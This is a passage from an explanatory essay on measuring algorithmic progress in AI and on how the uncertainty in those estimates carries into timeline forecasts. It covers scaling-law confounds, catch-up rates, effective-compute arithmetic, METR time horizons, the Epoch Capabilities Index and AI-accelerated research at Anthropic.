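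New methods and bigger training runs arrived in the same years, so their effects are hard to separate in the fit. Resampling shows part of this problem, because the coefficients vary widely from one resample to the next. But it can't show an error in how strongly loss responds to compute. In the preprint's fit, loss falls roughly as compute to the power −1/20, much more weakly than in the scaling law that the equation is based on. About 80% of the models with known compute lie between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, where the two relationships are hard to distinguish. If the response were stronger, more of the improvement would be attributed to compute and less to algorithms.

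The preprint has a partial answer, a comparison that needs no scaling law. It measures how much less compute later models used to reach scores similar to a reference model's. The halving times are 14.9 months with Megatron-LM as the reference, 5.9 with GPT-2 and 6.9 with Gopher. These estimates are roughly right, but each is based on few models, and they vary by a factor of 2.5 depending on the reference.

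### Labs with better software

The equation also assumes that every developer has equally good software on a given date. In his essay, Ho accepts that this is false and relays an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill. The fit understates algorithmic progress if labs with better methods also train bigger models, because it attributes some of the gains from those methods to compute, and overstates progress if those labs use less compute. Whitfill estimates that true growth could be up to nine times slower than the published estimate, which Ho calls potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". Dividing the logarithmic rate for 3x per year by nine gives 1.13x per year, or a doubling time of nearly six years.

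Resampling can't detect this bias, but comparing models from a single developer helps. Ho notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. He derives progress of 2x to 5x per year from the relationship between compute and score among OpenAI's non-reasoning models. That is one comparison on one benchmark, but it makes the ninefold correction look too large.

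### Gains that grow with scale

In the preferred equation, a year of progress saves the same proportion of compute for a small model as for a large one. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. According to Epoch AI's summary, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older design, at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. In the preprint's fit, the gain from the transformer barely depends on scale, rising from 6.6x at 10²² FLOP to 7.2x at 10²⁵.

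Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the experiments imply a total gain of more than 20,000x, or 2.23x per year. Most of that gain comes from two changes, the move from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and data. Much of the measured progress would then come from growth in compute, which made these two old ideas more valuable each year, and progress would slow if compute stopped growing.

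Ho finds the argument plausible but not decisive. The largest experiments used 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the result for 10²³ is an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude. The experiments also leave out gains from post-training and take the contribution of better data from earlier literature. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, adds that the size of the bias depends on how one measures progress. In his hypothetical example, a company that compares this year's methods with last year's finds a gain of about 3x at the new, threefold larger scale and 2.5x at the old one. The small difference is reassuring for year-on-year comparisons inside a company, but less so for Ho and colleagues' dataset, because compute grew about a millionfold between 2014 and 2023 by the preprint's estimate.

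The part that Gundlach and colleagues took from the literature may be the larger one. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with every combination of public recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two factors multiply, the total is 44x in six years, or 1.9x per year. The experiment is small and leaves out whatever companies keep secret. Still, both sets of controlled experiments give estimates near 2x per year, towards the slow end of the range from observational data, and they avoid confounding the effects of compute, date and lab.

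### Catching up with an existing model

Estimates far above 3x per year often measure catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model's capability. In a December 2025 analysis, Aaron Scher put this at 60x per year. Ho lists Scher's median estimate as 16x and his overall guess as 20x, with an 80% range of 2x to 200x.

Catching up to an existing model can take much less compute than developing the first one because of distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities for 3% of its training compute. The saving looks so large because the 3% excludes the compute used to train the original. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their dataset, so their estimate and Scher's measure somewhat different things. A catch-up rate helps predict when smaller developers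 will match today's best models, but not how much compute the next advance will need.

Catch-up estimates are also sensitive to single pairs of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. If compute requirements fell fivefold every month, they would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. Ho treats such cases as outliers and looks at the median across capability levels.

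### Ho's own range

The error bars on the published pretraining estimates Ho collected in 2026 run from about 1.1x to 300x per year. His own best guess for all training compute, including post-training, is 10x per year, with an 80% credible interval of 2x to 50x. The interval describes what he believes after weighing the evidence, and he says it might change from one day to the next.

On a logarithmic scale, Ho's range is about as wide as the NeurIPS version's pooled interval would be at the 80% level. The central estimate has risen from 3x to 10x per year, partly because newer studies find faster progress and include some post-training. Ho is uneasy about the 10x figure. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10x per year would make the later model's methods about a million times as efficient, although the two designs are fairly similar. He suspects that better data and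 scale-dependent gains explain most of the difference, but isn't sure that they are large enough to do so.

### The change in 2026

Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023, so resampling them can't capture anything later. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of 13 of the company's base models (models before post-training) on the same held-out code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted a kinked line to these losses, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

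This does not show that algorithmic progress became seven times as fast, because more compute lowers loss even if the methods stay the same. Separating the two effects would require knowing each model's training compute. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user suggests that the rate changed because OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then released the accumulated research all at once and used computing power it had not been using. If so, the earlier rate was unusually low and the later one is temporary. Over the whole period since GPT-3.5, the fitted line falls by roughly 0.045 a year, about twice the earlier rate.

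The measurement also has weaknesses. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions the small amount of held-out data and a possible distortion from a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. It also notes that loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when most of the company's progress came from post-training. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that, at the same base-model perplexity, the capabilities of open-weight reasoning models rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95% interval 35% to 75%). A rate based on loss includes none of that improvement. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader indices of capability show no matching break, and METR has so far offered only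 a hypothesis about why.

Even so, the new data are a good reason to treat 2 to 22 months as a historical estimate for 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues tested for a change of pace only at dates from 2016 to 2020, and they warn that the test had little statistical power. For current progress, Ho's range of 2x to 50x per year is better, though he gave it before OpenAI published its losses.

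## What happens when these ranges enter AI timeline arguments?

Many forecasts of when AI will reach some capability use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained through algorithmic progress. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, using methods three times as efficient as those of a base year, has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁶ base-year FLOP. The forecaster projects effective compute forward until it crosses a threshold that seems sufficient for the capability.

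Since the two factors multiply, their growth rates add in logarithms. If training compute grows by a factor c per year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor a, the time to gain a factor of 1,000 is

T = ln 1,000 / (ln c + ln a).

If training compute grows 5x per year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x, effective compute grows 15x per year, and the time T for a 1,000x increase is ln(1,000) / ln(15), or about 2.6 years. Epoch AI gives a range of 4x to 6x per year for training compute in its current list of key findings but no rate for algorithms, so a forecaster has to get that number elsewhere.

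| Training compute per year | Algorithmic efficiency per year | Time to gain a factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5x | 3x | 2.6 years |
| 4x to 6x | 2.8x to 4.4x (hypothetical) | 2.1 to 2.9 years |
| 4x to 6x | 2x to 50x (Ho's range) | 1.2 to 3.3 years |

The middle row supposes that researchers knew the algorithmic rate about as precisely as they know the growth of compute.

Each range in the last column pairs the two lowest rates and the two highest, so neither is a 90% interval. If the errors are independent, both rates are unlikely to sit at the same extreme, and the errors combine as the square root of the sum of squares. In the middle row, half-widths of 0.20 and 0.23 in natural logarithms combine to 0.30, whereas pairing the endpoints gives 0.43. The 90% interval is then 2.2 to 2.7 years, and 2.1 to 2.9 is closer to a 98% interval. But independence is doubtful. If Epoch overstated the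 growth of compute, a regression like Ho and colleagues' would tend to underestimate how much of the improvement came from algorithms, and the two errors would partly cancel.

The last row also mixes a 90% interval for compute with Ho's 80% interval for algorithms. Combining the two properly at the 80% level gives 1.3 to 3.0 years. Ho's interval gives almost exactly the same range with compute growth fixed at 5x, so a better estimate of compute growth would barely narrow the forecast.

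### From a past average to a future date

Even a correctly combined interval estimates the average growth rate only for the years the data cover. A forecast interval, or prediction interval, is supposed to contain a future value with a stated probability, as Recht explains in *Unimaginative Uncertainty* (2026). He complains that analysts nearly always build one by assuming a bell curve and going two standard deviations to each side, and he argues that most uncertainty can't be quantified.

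Some of the extra uncertainty is small and easy to quantify. Judging by how closely Epoch's trend line for training compute fits the data, a typical frontier language model lies within roughly a factor of two of the line. At a growth rate of 15x per year, a factor of two is about three months of growth.

A change in the growth rate causes larger forecast errors. For example, the interval for frontier models released before mid-2020 implied that training compute would grow a thousandfold in 3.3 to 3.9 years, but at the later growth rate it takes 4.7 years.

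Some changes in growth rates are foreseeable. Training runs have been getting longer, but developers will not wait indefinitely for a run to finish while better chips and methods appear. Epoch AI's 2025 draft on training durations assumed a limit of one year and fitted two trends. Actual training compute grew 4.8x per year, while the compute that the same hardware would supply in a full year grew 3.2x per year (2.3x to 4.3x). Epoch could calculate the second figure for only 19 models. The trend lines meet in March 2029, when training runs would reach the one-year limit. To estimate the uncertainty in that date, Epoch repeatedly resampled the models, refitted both lines and recorded where they crossed. The draft's analysis gives a 90% interval of February 2028 to November 2030, but its overview gives 2026 to 2036.

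The wider interval is more plausible. The gap between the lines shrinks by a factor of 4.8 / 3.2 = 1.5 per year. Even if the two slopes always moved together across resamples, that rate would vary between about 1.3x and 1.8x, which makes the crossing date at least as uncertain as the narrow interval implies. Any independent variation in the slopes would spread the crossing dates much further, because nearly parallel lines cross much later.

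The date also depends on the assumed limit on run length. Epoch's central date moves to 2031 if developers accept three-year runs. With a six-month limit, which Epoch derived in its most aggressive earlier scenario, the lines would cross around mid-2027.

After the crossing, compute would grow only as fast as developers add hardware, which is 3.2x per year by this fit or 2.4x by another estimate in the draft. If algorithms still improved 3x per year, a 1,000-fold gain would take 3.1 to 3.5 years, longer than the hypothetical range of 2.1 to 2.9 years.

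### Scenarios, polls and judgement

Epoch sometimes handles such possibilities with scenarios. The EU's AI Act applies extra rules to models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many notable models will pass thresholds like this.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Notable models released in 2030 | Of those, near the frontier | Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 |
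|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | 3 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | 11 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | 56 | 528 |

Each projection's 80% interval covers only uncertainty in price-performance, the length of training runs and how compute is spread across models. The three inputs in the middle columns have no probabilities. The number of models released each year shows why Epoch treated them separately. Exponential growth of 18% a year since 2010 gives 162 models in 2030, while a straight line, which fits the counts from 2010 to 2024 slightly better, gives 68. An interval around either curve would not include the uncertainty about which curve to use.

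Epoch also used judgement in building the scenarios. It lowered its investment figures for the median and aggressive cases after finding that they implied unreasonable electricity demand in 2030, and it compared its assumptions with forecasts from 13 staff members.

Epoch AI's older Direct Approach model, published in 2023, forecasts the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI whose wide deployment would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution. The model puts a probability distribution on every input, including the amount of effective compute required for transformative AI. Each simulation draws a value for every input, then calculates effective compute year by year. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of simulations in which effective compute has passed the required amount.

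Epoch took the algorithmic rate from computer vision, 2.5x per year with an 80% interval of 1.8x to 6.0x, and multiplied it by a factor from an internal poll to allow for the difference between fields. It derived the requirement by extrapolating a scaling law to the point where a human judge would need a very long text to tell a model's scientific writing from an expert's. That point depends partly on how many times more text a human needs than an ideal judge, which Epoch estimated from another internal poll at 53, with 15th and 85th percentiles of 10 and 290.

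The median date was 2029, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 2025 and 2084. Epoch said these were not its authors' all-things-considered views and that models of this type can exaggerate the chance of very long timelines. Presumably the late dates come mostly from simulations in which spending and algorithmic progress approach their assumed limits before compute reaches the requirement. Bootstrapping the growth rates more carefully would do little to refine those limits or the requirement.

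More recent forecasts also adjust measured rates by hand. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They belong to the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress. In their simplest model, they assume that the speedup AI gives programmers, minus one, grows exponentially.

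In surveys, Anthropic's employees put that speedup at 1.25x and, seven months later, at 4x. The quantity in the model, which is the speedup minus one, therefore went from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model was above its long-term trend. Kokotajlo settles on five months, partly in deference to researchers who sense slower growth. He puts the present speedup at 2x and the speedup from an automated coder at 20x, which is a little over four doublings away. Starting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in about May 2027 with a two-month doubling time, November 2027 with 3.5 months and May 2028 with five.

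The starting point is also uncertain. A METR study found speedups of 1.04x to 1.2x, but METR thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2x would push Kokotajlo's date back by nearly a year.

For their overall forecasts, the three weight this method against two others, one using revenue and one using the length of tasks that AI can complete. The methods give similar dates, which they find somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since all three only set the threshold within the same model of effective compute. Kokotajlo's overall median is November 2027 and his 90th percentile is April 2030. Lifland's are January 2030 and October 2070. They share a model and most of their evidence, so the forty-year gap in the late tail comes largely from judgement. (Both forecasts assume that developers go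 as fast as is technically feasible.)

### Extrapolating task length

Another approach extrapolates capability itself rather than the inputs. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR fits a curve of success rate against task length and finds where it crosses 50%. It then resamples the tasks and refits the curve to get a range for the horizon. Fitting a log-linear trend to the horizons from each resample gives a range for the doubling time.

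Epoch AI reproduces METR's results up to November 2025, and much stronger models have come out since. In these results, GPT-4, from March 2023, had a time horizon of 5.4 minutes (2.5 to 9.7), and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a time horizon of 4.8 hours (1.8 to 20.4). The horizon therefore doubled every 5.6 months between the two models. With GPT-4 held fixed, the doubling time is 7.4 months at the low end of Opus 4.5's range and 4.1 months at the high end.

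The upper end of the range for Opus 4.5 is more than four times the estimate, compared with less than twice for GPT-4. Opus 4.5 averaged 75% on METR's tasks, which left few hard enough to show where its success rate drops to half. That point therefore depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve, which resampling the tasks does not change. Alexander Barry, a statistician who spent several months studying METR's model, writes in *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost* that the model increasingly affects the results. Forecasters also have to decide what horizon would be enough for an automated coder. Lifland and colleagues call this a huge weakness of the method, because it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to one. They add that people disagree strongly about how much the trend should accelerate as effective compute grows.

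### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI fitted a kinked line to the record scores from December 2021 to December 2025 and found that the rate of progress nearly doubled in April 2024, from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% interval for the ratio is 1.3x to 3.1x, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch resampled all 149 models and identified the record-holders again each time. This is better than resampling only the records, because whether a model sets a record depends on the models before it.

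Some kind of acceleration seems well supported, but the evidence for an abrupt break is weaker. Only 17 models set records, and the kinked line's BIC was 3.4 points lower than the straight line's, which corresponds to odds of between 5 and 6 to 1 in favor of the kinked line. Epoch did not compare the kinked line with a smooth curve. It did find a similar break in METR's time horizons, whose growth sped up by 40% in October 2024.

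In a newer analysis, Epoch AI separates reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, from the rest. Since the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, the record has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. In June 2026 the record was about 162, so 14 points a year would have taken it to about 168 by November, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe this score as above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

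Epoch changed how it calculates the index's uncertainty in the same month. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, written with Emilia Álvarez, gives the reasons as better-justified uncertainty estimates and the ability to compare models directly. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch starts with broad prior distributions for all of these and updates them on the scores. The result is a large set of plausible combinations of values. A 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of a model's capability across them, and given the equation and the priors, it does contain the true value with 90% probability. To compare two models,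 an analyst can count how often one beats the other across the combinations, which takes account of errors that the two share.

The new intervals still depend on choices made before the fit. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so those two have no uncertainty and every other interval is relative to them. The equation also can't handle scores of exactly 0 or 100%, so Epoch changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objects to this adjustment in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. On the equation's log-odds scale, 99.9% is 6.9 and 99% is 4.6, so the choice of cutoff could matter a good deal for the strongest models, which have the most near-perfect scores.

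### When AI speeds up the research

All these extrapolations become less reliable if progress in AI changes the speed of AI research. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing employees and reviewing internal data. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

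Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the interval omits uncertainty from the choice of method, mostly at the low end. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

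METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. On that guess, Anthropic without AI's help would be going about 1.2 times as fast as before. Outsiders can't easily check the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

If the estimate is even roughly right, a constant exponential rate is the wrong model for the coming years, since better AI would keep raising the rate. Resampling data from before October 2025 could not have revealed this, because at most a little of the progress in those data came from AI doing research. The data also predate the 2026 change in OpenAI's pretraining losses. If faster research doubled the logarithmic rate of algorithmic progress without changing compute growth, algorithmic progress would rise from 3x to 9x per year, and the factor of 1,000 would take 1.8 years instead of 2.6. That is outside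 the hypothetical range of 2.1 to 2.9 years but well inside the one based on Ho's judgement.

A measured base rate is still a better start than none. METR could describe Anthropic's progress as twice as fast only because it had an earlier rate for comparison, and anyone who expects AI to accelerate research needs a rate to apply the acceleration to. A forecaster can start from 2.6 years, then shorten it to 1.8 to account for faster research or lengthen it to 3.5 to account for a limit on training time. Others can dispute each adjustment separately, which is harder to do with a date picked by intuition.
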